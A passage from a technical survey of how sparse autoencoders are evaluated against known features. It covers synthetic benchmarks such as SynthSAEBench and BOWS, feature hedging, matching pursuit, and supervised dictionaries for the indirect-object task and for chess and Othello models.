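Most of the synthetic tests described so far had at most a few dozen features, and each group generated its own data, often with the structure its method assumed. This makes the results hard to compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench as a common replacement, a fixed synthetic dataset with 16,384 known features that correlate, form trees and overlap in superposition.

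### Generating an activation

Each feature $i$ has a fixed unit-length direction $g_i$ and a target rate $p_i$, the share of samples on which it should fire. The generator produces one activation as follows:

1. Draw a normally distributed number $u_i$ for every feature. Each $u_i$ is a weighted sum of 25 random factors that all features share, plus noise of its own, so the numbers correlate.
2. Let feature $i$ fire if $u_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a rate of 1%, this threshold is 2.33.
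3. Draw a strength for each firing feature from a normal distribution, and set negative values to zero.
4. Switch off every feature whose parent is off.
5. Where several children of one parent are still on, keep one at random, because siblings exclude each other.
6. Scale each child's strength by its parent's strength on this sample, relative to the parent's average.
7. Multiply the directions by the resulting strengths $z_i$ and add them up, along with a constant offset:

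$$x = b + \sum_i z_i\, g_i .$$

Steps 4 and 5 would make children fire too rarely, so the generator raises their firing rates beforehand. If a parent fires on 10% of samples and each of its four children has a target of 2%, each child starts step 2 with a firing rate of 32%.

The standard configuration has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features fire on a sample. The most frequent feature fires on 40% of samples and the rarest on 0.05%. 128 trees contain 10,880 of the features, and the other 5,504 stand alone. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every parent has four children. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

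The correlations create much weaker dependence between features than the trees do. By the paper's formulas, $u_i$ and $u_j$ typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. At +0.05, two features that each fire on 1% of samples fire together on 1.4 samples in 10,000, compared with 1 if they were independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried stronger correlations and found slightly lower F1 scores, but the generator shrinks all correlations when the matrix would otherwise become invalid, which should limit the typical value to about 0.08 with 25 factors. A correlated prior like the one Li and Baker's group proposed, whose toy cases have correlations of 0.8, would find almost no correlation to exploit here.

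### Scores on the benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report averages over five training runs for each type of SAE:

| SAE | F1 at L0 = 25 | F1 at L0 = 20 | MCC at L0 = 25 | Variance explained at L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 78% |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 80% |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 79% |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 84% |

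Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activation from nested prefixes of their latents, detect features better than the other SAEs, but reconstruct activations worse than most of them. They still detect features clearly worse than supervised probes. Logistic regression on the activations, trained with the true labels for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, has a mean F1 of 0.974, so most of the information is linearly readable and the SAEs fail to extract all of it.

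The size of Matryoshka's lead depends on the sparsity. On average, about 25 of the 4,096 most frequent features fire at once, yet BatchTopK and JumpReLU detect features better at an L0 of 20 than at 25, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to absorption. If each design uses the better of these two settings, the lead shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK even has a slightly higher MCC than Matryoshka. The true L0 is not known for a language model, and choosing the wrong one can harm the learned features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low and learn other faulty mixtures when it is too high.

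### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, most features cannot have a latent of their own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that the features without a latent then distort the atoms of the features that have one, an effect they call feature hedging.

It follows from least squares. Take two features of strength 1 with perpendicular directions $g_1$ and $g_2$, and a single latent that fires exactly when feature 1 does. The atom that minimises the squared error is the average activation when the latent is on, minus the average when it is off:

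$$a = g_1 + \big[P(2 \text{ given } 1) - P(2 \text{ given not } 1)\big]\, g_2 .$$

The offset takes up the rest, $P(2 \text{ given not } 1)\,g_2$. In Chanin and colleagues' four toy cases, the formula gives:

| Relation between the features | Rate of feature 2 when 1 is on | Rate of feature 2 when 1 is off | Share of $g_2$ in the atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Feature 2 is a child of 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
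| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained behaved accordingly. With independent features, the atom was correct and the offset contained $g_2$ with a weight of 0.2. In the nested case, the atom contained about a quarter as much of $g_2$ as of $g_1$. This is slightly more than the formula gives because the encoder also adapts. A calculation that allows for this gives 0.24. A strong L1 penalty removed the mixing for weakly correlated features, where a mixed latent fires more often, but not for nested or negatively correlated features, where mixing adds no firings.

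Unlike absorption, hedging gets worse as a dictionary gets narrower. A Matryoshka SAE is prone to hedging because its first prefix acts as a very narrow SAE. A correlated prior on the latents would not remove hedging, since the missing feature has no latent to correlate with.

On SynthSAEBench, hedging limits how well any SAE of the recommended width can match the true feature directions. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, David Chanin reports training 4,096 atoms on the features' true strengths, as if the encoder were perfect, and getting an MCC of only about 0.87. The true directions would have scored 1, but they do not minimise reconstruction error when three quarters of the features are missing from the dictionary.

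Hedging is harder to measure in a language model. Chanin and colleagues took SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and continued training them with and without 64 added latents. They measured how far the old atoms moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement within a space spanned by 64 random directions. The result fell steeply as the SAEs became wider but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. The random directions are a weak control because real activations vary mostly along certain directions, and both old and new atoms probably tend to lie along those. The trend with width is therefore better evidence than the positive value at the widest setting.

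### Fitting superposition noise

Matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time based on what remains to be explained, explains the most variance on SynthSAEBench but has the lowest F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspected that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions. To test this, they kept the 16,384 features but varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Having fewer dimensions makes the directions overlap more, which reduced the variance explained by every other type of SAE but increased it for matching pursuit, even as matching pursuit's MCC and F1 fell.

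The earlier formula for chance similarity shows why this is possible. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random atoms has a cosine of about 0.15 with the remaining error, so selecting it removes about 2% of the squared error. In 256 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.25 and selecting the atom removes 6.5%. At that rate, ten selections in a row could remove about half the error, even if none of the selected atoms corresponded to a feature that was present. An ordinary encoder cannot choose atoms by their similarity to the remaining error.

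Chanin found the same weakness in an encoder that uses the reconstruction error to correct its first estimate of the code. A single small correction improved recovery, but with more than three, explained variance rose and the latents no longer tracked the true features. This supports Bricken and colleagues' worry about powerful encoders, and it matters for structured priors because several of them replace the simple encoder with a stronger one.

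Chanin found a similar pattern on Gemma 2 2B in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. The matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same L0, but they were worse at predicting labelled properties from one or 16 latents and showed more absorption. He trained only three matching-pursuit SAEs and did not consider the comparison rigorous, but Cao and colleagues' result on GPT-2 agrees with his.

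### From the benchmark to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the benchmark's activations are built that way. They argue that a design that fails on the benchmark has little chance of working on a real model, where the assumption may hold only approximately.

This argument can only count against a design. It also assumes the benchmark is no harder than a language model in any way that matters, which is uncertain for superposition. The average best overlap between the benchmark's directions is 0.15. By the earlier formula, a billion random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would have a best overlap of about 0.13, and wider models would have less. A method that fails on the benchmark because of accidental overlaps might therefore do better on a large model.

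As evidence that the rankings carry over, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to five patterns that also occur in language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on quality scores despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit does the opposite.
- Supervised probes beat SAEs.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally.

One generator reproduces all five of these, which is encouraging. But researchers had reported them all before the benchmark existed, so none was a prediction, and the language-model side of the comparison relies on proxy metrics.

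Chanin let Claude Opus 4.6 work on SynthSAEBench as a largely autonomous research agent. Within about two days, it had raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. A commenter's agents then reached an F1 of 0.989, better than the supervised probes, by dropping latents whose removal barely affected the reconstruction. On language models, the improved encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best on the synthetic data, and with a smaller correction Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. He suspected that the agent had partly optimised for this one synthetic model. The benchmark gain was many times larger than the differences between training runs, but even a gain that large may not mean progress on real activations.

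Another weakness is that the settings may not match a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a model has, or how strongly they correlate, nest and overlap. When they varied several settings, Matryoshka SAEs usually still had the best recovery and matching pursuit the best reconstruction. But when they made each feature's strength vary widely, plain L1 SAEs had the best MCC, and they could not explain why. The choice of design would therefore depend partly on how widely feature strengths vary in a real model.

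The comparison also favours Matryoshka SAEs because it tests a design for hierarchical features on data generated from trees. The generator fills the trees level by level, starting with the most frequent features, so the 4,096 most frequent features all belong to trees. The 5,504 features outside the trees are the rarest, and an SAE of the recommended width would mostly ignore them. The prefix sizes also match the trees. The first prefix has 128 latents, the same as the number of roots, and the next two have 512 and 2,048, close to the 640 features in the top two levels and the 2,688 in the top three. Someone training an SAE on a language model would not know how many features each level contains.

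The advantage persisted with trees that had six levels below the root and two children per parent, so it does not depend on a close match at every level. But none of the reported variations removed the trees. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which used 3,200 independent features with equal firing rates, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. According to Shi and colleagues, Matryoshka recovered 0.03%, though BatchTopK and JumpReLU also recovered almost nothing. A structured prior needs to be tested on data with and without the structure it assumes, because users do not know which kind a language model resembles.

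### Nested features and plain L1 SAEs

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* tests nesting in a simpler setting. It studies when an SAE recovers nested features and when it merges them, which is problem MAIS-O43 in Lionel Levine's 2026 research agenda. The agenda fully specifies the data, the SAE and the training, so the researcher had little room to choose a favourable setup.

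The data have 256 features, divided into 128 pairs, in 64 dimensions. In a chosen fraction of the pairs, one feature is the parent and the other can fire only when the parent does. Each feature fires on one sample in 32, except nested children, which fire on one in 1,024. Recovery means every true feature has its own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The full design combines 11 nesting fractions, five L1 penalties and dictionaries of 128, 256 or 512 atoms, with 20 training runs for each combination.

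*A Dominant Diffuse Phase* reports 200 runs under the exact protocol, covering ten of the 165 combinations. None recovered the full dictionary, and none contained an atom that met the definition of a merged pair. A companion set of 3,300 runs covered all combinations with a faster and more common training method and also produced no recoveries or merges, though a third of these runs had only 128 atoms and could not have recovered 256 features. In the protocol runs, the typical feature's best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.35 for random atoms. Training for twice as long made almost no difference.

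Reconstruction error was around 0.1% of the signal or less, but this is weak evidence that the dictionaries recovered the true features. The learned codes had between 75 and 123 active latents on average, while between four and eight true features were active. A dictionary of 64 perpendicular directions and their opposites would reconstruct any 64-dimensional activation exactly with about 64 active latents, and it could do so without matching any true feature.

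A rough calculation suggests why training produced dense codes. When an SAE with the true atoms computes a sparse code in a single pass, the other active features disturb each latent by about 0.5, compared with true strengths of 1 to 2. With eight active features, these errors add about 1 to the loss. The dictionary of perpendicular directions has no reconstruction error, and its L1 penalty is only about 0.3 even at the highest setting in the protocol. With penalties this weak, a dense code has a lower loss than a sparse but inaccurate one. The paper does not establish the cause but names the single-pass encoder as one candidate.

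The result is strong evidence that a plain L1 SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly without finding their features, and that this doesn't depend on an unlucky initialization. It doesn't show that all flat SAEs must fail under heavy superposition. TopK's success with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions suggests that a hard limit on active latents can prevent the dense solution, although that test required a cosine similarity of only 0.8.

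The diagram also gives little evidence about nesting. SAEs failed just as badly when no pair was nested, and the protocol makes children rarer whenever it nests them, so the effect of nesting can't be separated from the effect of rarity. Matryoshka SAEs and the other hierarchical designs have not yet been run on these data. They might do no better, since they were designed to correct how SAEs handle parents and children when the atoms already resemble features. The companion runs took about 30 GPU-hours in total, so testing the structured designs would take little compute. A fair test should fix the true L0 for all of them and keep the children's firing rate constant as the nesting changes.

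### Co-occurrence from real text

In both benchmarks, the researchers invented the statistics of the features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) instead takes them from real text, in a setting called Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS). The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as "the". Each feature is 1 if its word occurs anywhere in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs and 0 otherwise. The features are therefore fully known, and they occur together as often as the words do in the articles.

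A small network then compresses the 10,000 values into a vector with far fewer dimensions, $m$, and reconstructs them:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The compressed vector $h$ serves as the activation, and the column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of word $i$. In SynthSAEBench the directions are random and unrelated to which features fire together. In BOWS the network learns the directions, so they can depend on the statistics of the text, and a researcher can still read them from the weights.

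The reconstruction of a word has two parts besides the constant $b_i$:

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The sum over the other words is interference. In Elhage and colleagues' account, it is mostly noise, which the network reduces by keeping directions apart and removes by clipping. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can also help, and call this constructive interference. Suppose two words always occur together and the network has one dimension for both, with $w_1 = w_2 = 0.71$. When both occur, each word contributes 0.5 to its own reconstruction and receives 0.5 from the other, so both values come out as 1. If only one word occurred, both values would come out as 0.5, so the benefit depends on the words occurring together.

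The trained networks made use of this by pointing "Christmas" in a similar direction to "December", so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When the network received "Beatles" or a band member's surname alone, it hardly reconstructed the word. In real text, it explained more than half of the variance of these words, and context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". Clipping and a negative offset kept the network from reconstructing "Beatles" in similar contexts where the word was absent. Small values of $m$ and weight decay (a standard training penalty on large weights) both encouraged such solutions, because sharing directions between correlated words needs smaller weights.

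For correlated priors, this means that features that are more correlated may also have directions that overlap more. The Gaussian model discussed earlier cannot separate correlation from overlap. A sparse method could in principle use this link by expecting latents that fire together to have similar atoms. But hedging produces the same pattern, since atoms also pick up components of correlated features that have no latent of their own. In a language model, overlapping atoms could therefore reflect the model's own geometry or a fault of the SAE. BOWS could distinguish these explanations because the learned atoms can be compared with the true directions.

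Overlap between features also makes recovery scores more lenient. An atom halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If the features have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the atom's cosine with each rises to 0.87, and a threshold of 0.8 would count both as recovered by that one atom. BOWS would need a stricter threshold, one-to-one matching, and a check on when each latent fires.

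The directions for the months of the year form a circle in BOWS because neighbouring months often occur in the same texts. By construction, however, the months are 12 separate features, and several can be present at once. A block-sparse code might represent the circle as one two-dimensional feature and fail to record which months occurred. Prieto and colleagues contrast this circle with those in networks trained on modular addition, where the inputs don't correlate but the computation needs sines and cosines. A benchmark for group priors should include both kinds of circle.

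BOWS still differs greatly from a language model. Its features don't vary in strength, and it ignores word order. Its samples are also much less sparse than SAEs usually assume. A 20-line block averages more than 1,000 words, so even without function words and repetitions, a few hundred features are probably active at once. Shorter blocks would reduce that number. Neighbouring blocks also appear to overlap almost completely, which would give a prior over time an artificial advantage unless a researcher separated them.

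The network also does not store all the known features well. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues classified 522 words as recoverable by a linear readout and 4,073 as needing a nonlinear one, using a threshold of 50% explained variance. More than half of the 10,000 words apparently met neither standard, and a benchmark should not penalise an SAE for missing those. They propose BOWS as a benchmark for SAEs but did not train any on it, so whether a correlated prior recovers its features better than a flat one remains untested.

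## Features known from the task: indirect objects and board games

With a model trained for a real task, unlike with SynthSAEBench and BOWS, researchers know only a few facts that the output should depend on. They can read these facts from the input. In 2024, two groups began using such facts as labels to test dictionaries, one with sentences about people and the other with board games.

### A supervised dictionary for indirect objects

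In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (first released in 2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) gave GPT-2 Small sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". The model should continue with "Anna", the indirect object. Earlier research had found the attention heads responsible. Some detect which name occurs twice and where, and others then copy the remaining name to the output.

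Makelov and colleagues therefore described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). They assumed that a head's activation $a$ is roughly an average plus one vector per attribute:

$$a \approx \bar a + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}.$$

To get the vector for "the indirect object is Anna", they averaged the activations over all prompts where this is true and subtracted the average over all prompts:

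$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Anna}} = \mathbb E[a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Anna}] - \mathbb E[a].$$

The result is a supervised feature dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. If a linear classifier cannot detect an attribute at all, that attribute's vectors shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows.

The averages separate the attributes only if the attributes vary independently. Suppose Anna came first in 80% of her prompts, while the indirect object came first in 50% of prompts overall. Her vector would then also contain 0.3 times the difference between the two position vectors. Makelov and colleagues avoided this by choosing names and positions independently. For other tasks they recommend fitting all the vectors jointly by least squares.

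### Approximation, control and interpretability

The approximation test replaces the activations of a group of heads with their reconstructions and measures how much of the logit difference remains. The logit difference is the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the two names. A second version keeps only the average and the reconstruction error, to check whether the error still contains the answer.

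The control test edits one attribute in an activation, such as changing the name Anna to Beth. With the supervised dictionary, this means subtracting the vector for Anna and adding the one for Beth. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next token as it does when researchers insert the activation from a real prompt about Beth. An SAE's latents have no labels, so Makelov and colleagues used an algorithm to remove and add a few latents, choosing those that brought the activation closest to the target. In a stricter version, they chose latents by how well their firing matched the names.

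An SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could pass this test without separating them. Swapping that latent would change the name but also overwrite everything else. The test therefore also records what share of the original reconstruction an edit removes.

To test interpretability, Makelov and colleagues compared each latent's firing with sets of prompts that share a property, such as "the indirect object is Anna" or "the repeated name comes first", and counted an F1 score above 0.8 as a clear match. Supervised features pass this test by definition. As a harder check, the researchers split the heads' attention scores into products of pairs of supervised features. Most products were close to zero, and the large ones mostly matched the known mechanism.

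The supervised dictionary did well on approximation and control. SAEs trained only on activations from this task also approximated well, but L1 SAEs were much worse at control. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, as did Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. In the best comparison, TopK had three active latents, like the supervised dictionary, and each edit swapped one latent for another. SAEs trained on general web text did worse on both tests. The good control results therefore apply to dictionaries trained on data where little varies except the three attributes. Finding the same features in ordinary text is much harder.

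The labels also revealed two failures that reconstruction error would not have shown. In one head that uses both names, removing either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5, but the vectors for the indirect object are slightly longer than those for the repeated name. At the best setting, SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the indirect objects but only 10% of the repeated names. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the indirect-object vectors from the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. In the same head, the SAEs also split the two-valued position attribute into ten or more latents, which fired on mostly separate sets of prompts with no clear meaning.

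### SAGE

This approach requires someone to have already found the relevant heads, and it needs a separate SAE for each place in the model. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) removed both requirements.

To find where an attribute matters, they take two prompts that differ only in that attribute. The exact test would insert one prompt's value on each connection between two heads into the model's run on the other prompt, then measure the change in the logit difference $L$. Repeating this for every connection is expensive, so they estimate the change from gradients:

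$$\Delta L \approx (e_2 - e_1)\cdot\tfrac12\big(\nabla L_1 + \nabla L_2\big).$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the values on the connection for the two prompts, and $\nabla L_1$ and $\nabla L_2$ are the gradients of $L$ with respect to that value. One forward and one backward pass per prompt are enough to score all connections. They average the scores over 250 prompt pairs, keep the highest-scoring connections and confirm by ablation that these matter.

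They also let the strength of each supervised vector vary between prompts, fitting it by least squares. They reuse SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every head adds its output. To reconstruct one head's output, they take the latents active on the residual stream, keep those whose atoms align best with the head's output, and fit new strengths by least squares. This requires much less training, but it tests the atoms more than the codes, because the SAE's own strengths are used only to show which latents are active.

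On the indirect-object task, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both approximation measures, and over 90% of edits made with it were correct. Two public SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did worse. Even changing 16 of their latents rarely had the intended effect for the repeated name or the order.

Venhoff and colleagues then used a simpler task, continuing a repeated pattern of names, on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, the supervised dictionary made more than 80% of edits correctly, compared with 40% to 50% for the SAEs when they could change 16 latents. When limited to two latents, the SAE with 65,000 latents succeeded on 25% of examples and the one with 16,000 on about 5%. SAGE thus lets researchers run the tests on a larger model without knowing its mechanism. Someone still has to choose the attributes and write prompts that vary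 them, so the method covers narrow tasks rather than the model's features in general.

### Board-game models

Board games provide many more labels. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a transformer, now called OthelloGPT, trained on move sequences from Othello without any input showing the board. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them.

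*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used this model and a similar one trained on 16 million human chess games, which predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Both have eight layers and 512 dimensions. A board-state property is a yes-or-no function of the board. For chess, the paper listed 768 properties of the form "this piece is on this square" and 140 strategic ones, such as whether a player is in check. Othello has another 128, for two colours on 64 squares, which brings the total to slightly over 1,000.

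Their first score, coverage, measures whether a single latent tracks each property. Let a latent count as on when it exceeds a fraction $t$ of its largest value. With $G$ as the set of properties,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{i,\,t}\; F_1\big(\text{latent } i \text{ is on at } t;\; g\big).$$

The second score, board reconstruction, allows several latents to share a property:

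1. On 1,000 games, find every property that a latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95, and label the latent with these properties.
2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a property holds whenever any latent with that label is on.
3. Compute the F1 of the predicted pieces for each board, ignoring empty squares, and average over boards.

Splitting a property across several latents lowers its coverage score much more than its reconstruction score. Suppose three latents each fire on a different 30% of the positions with a white knight on f3, and nowhere else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3, so the property's coverage score is 0.46. Together they fire on 90% of those positions, which gives a reconstruction F1 of 0.95. Karvonen and colleagues found many such latents, which respond to a combination of pieces rather than to one piece.

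| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Linear probes can recover nearly all of the board, so missing information cannot explain a low SAE score for piece positions. The scores also distinguished dictionaries that older measures could not. SAEs with 8,192 latents had higher coverage than SAEs with 4,096, though they were no better on sparsity or on how well the model predicted moves from reconstructed activations.

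Both controls, the probes and the untrained model, are needed to read the strategic scores:

| Property | Linear probe | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

The high score for having a queen means little, because an SAE on an untrained model does nearly as well. One likely reason is that queens tend to be captured as the game goes on, so the length of the transcript helps predict whether a player still has one. The SAE's score of 0.54 for giving check is barely above its control. For forks, even the probe does poorly, so the model may not represent them linearly, and an SAE should not be penalized for missing them.

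Karvonen and colleagues also ignored pieces on their starting squares when scoring board reconstruction. Without this exclusion, an SAE on the first layer scores 0.52, even though that layer contains very little board information, because position in the transcript already shows how far the opening has progressed. With the exclusion, the SAE scores 0.01. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent control in language-model benchmarks.

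### Later uses

Later researchers have used the labels to choose SAEs as well as to evaluate them. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a chess model that imitates players of different strengths, and selects the dictionaries whose individual latents best match 93 labelled concepts. Those labels can no longer be used to test the chosen dictionaries independently, and the study uses a separate set of concepts for its main analysis.

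*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight SAE designs on OthelloGPT at similar sparsity, with an average of 184 to 260 active latents. Board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so design matters a great deal even when sparsity is similar. Two of the designs were SpaDE, whose latents respond to distance from a learned point, and a variant of it. None of the eight had a prior for trees, groups or persistence over time.

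They also noticed that the evaluation code divides Othello coverage by 192 properties (three states for each of 64 squares) but masks the 64 properties for empty squares, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.67. If the 0.52 in the table above has the same divisor, it corresponds to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and individual latents track the board much better than they appear to from the published figure. The correction may not apply, though, because the published description lists only 128 properties.

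### Dependencies fixed by the rules

Board games are useful for testing structured priors mainly because the rules determine how the labels depend on one another. In chess, being able to castle kingside implies being able to castle, so the first property is a child of the second. White's king is always on exactly one square. In Othello, a filled square stays filled. Researchers can therefore test tree, group and temporal priors against relations given by the rules instead of relations inferred from an SAE.

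The chess square f3 is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so it is always in exactly one of thirteen states. (Squares on the first and last ranks have only eleven, because pawns cannot stand there.) If the model adds a vector $v_s$ to the activation when f3 is in state $s$, we can move $v_{\text{empty}}$ into the constant offset. An empty f3 then adds nothing, and a piece $p$ adds $v_p - v_{\text{empty}}$. A block of twelve latents can represent all twelve kinds of piece, and it should be active whenever f3 is occupied.

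An ordinary group prior captures only part of this structure, because it allows any mixture of knight, bishop and rook within an active block. A full board has 32 pieces, so 32 active blocks would have 384 free strengths to describe a 512-dimensional activation, which is hardly sparse. A prior that also allows at most one active latent per block would match the rules and have only 32 free strengths.

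Karvonen and colleagues tested only flat SAEs, but their labels and games would be enough to score a group prior:

1. On training games, fit a linear classifier for the thirteen states of each square to each block's latents, and match blocks to squares one to one so that the total score is highest.
2. On test games, compute the F1 for each of the thirteen states and average them.
3. Compute the F1 of each single latent in the block for each piece.
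4. Repeat all of this with twelve latents per square chosen from a flat SAE, with random groups of latents, and with an SAE trained on an untrained model.

Plain accuracy would be misleading in step 2. If f3 is empty in 60% of positions, a classifier that always predicts "empty" has 60% accuracy but an average F1 of 0.06. Step 3 is needed because a rotated block would still do well in step 2, even though no latent stood for a particular piece. A plain group prior should pass only step 2, while a prior with one active latent per block should pass steps 2 and 3. The flat SAE in step 4 must have the same total width as the structured one and a similar L0, or a difference in capacity could look like an effect of the prior.

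However, the same 768 features can also be grouped by piece. The white king's 64 features are mutually exclusive, as are the twelve features for f3. If each latent can belong to only one block, the prior cannot represent both relations.

### Whether the labels are the model's variables

A dictionary can also score badly because the model divides the task differently from the researcher. Makelov and colleagues raised this concern about board-game labels, and acknowledged that their own tests depend on the attributes they chose. Of the alternatives they tried, labelling the first, second and third names in the sentence approximated the model's behaviour poorly, while labelling each name together with its position gave almost the same reconstructions as their original choice. The approximation test can therefore rule out some sets of attributes, but it can't distinguish between others that perform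 about equally well.

OthelloGPT is a clear case of wrong labels. Early linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, and that linear probes for these labels are over 99% accurate. If turns alternate and both colours are equally common on a square, a latent that perfectly tracks "my disc is on this square" agrees with "black" only half the time, so its F1 for "black" is 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only the positions before White's move, where "mine" always means white.

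The choice of labels also determines which structure a prior should assume. A disc that stays black for ten moves is a constant feature under the black and white labels. Under the "mine" and "yours" labels, it switches at nearly every move, so a prior that penalizes changes over time would discourage learning it. Whether the square is occupied persists under both sets of labels. A temporal prior suited to the rules of the game could therefore be badly suited to the model.

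Interventions provide the best reply to the objection that the model may not use the properties a probe finds. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) changed the discs represented in OthelloGPT's activations by adding the corresponding probe directions. The model's predicted moves then matched the legal moves on the altered board almost without error, even after several changes at once. Changing a property that the model did not use would not have this effect. However, the test made success easier, because they intervened at every layer and tried many intervention strengths for each example.

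Their main result, however, shows that a successful intervention does not settle which variables the model uses. They trained a second probe, which has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each of the three states, and combines them through a matrix $B$ computed from the activation:

$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^\top B f_c .$$

This probe is also about 99% accurate. It has 57.5% as many parameters as the 192 separate directions, which can be calculated from it, and interventions based on it work just as well. The model's variables could therefore be 192 separate features or a smaller set of squares and states that the model combines. Finding the shared parts does not raise the coverage score, so coverage cannot be used to test whether a prior designed to find them has succeeded.

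Interventions on the model's later computations have weaker effects. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons by short logical rules about the board, such as a pattern of discs that makes a move legal. The rules accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, the probability of the move that pattern made legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. The same drop occurred in 0.8% of cases where a different pattern made the move legal. These figures exclude the squares near the centre, where the contrast was smaller. The neurons contribute to the behaviour their rules describe, but the model usually still predicts the move without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other mechanisms they have not found.

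High scores on these tasks are therefore more trustworthy than low ones. A latent that predicts "my knight is on f3" almost perfectly on new games, and far better than any latent from an untrained model, carries real information about that knight. A low score counts against a dictionary only if probes can decode the property and interventions show that the model uses it. Even then, the dictionary may have divided the same information in another valid way. Researchers can avoid this last ambiguity by testing dictionaries on models whose units are fixed by construction instead of on a trained chess model.

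## Language models built with known internal units

Researchers can use the rules of chess to work out what a chess model's activations might represent, but not which directions represent it. They can know both if they build a network so that its own parts serve as reference units. In October 2026, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*) built a small language model this way specifically to test dictionary learning.

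### A layer whose output is a known sum

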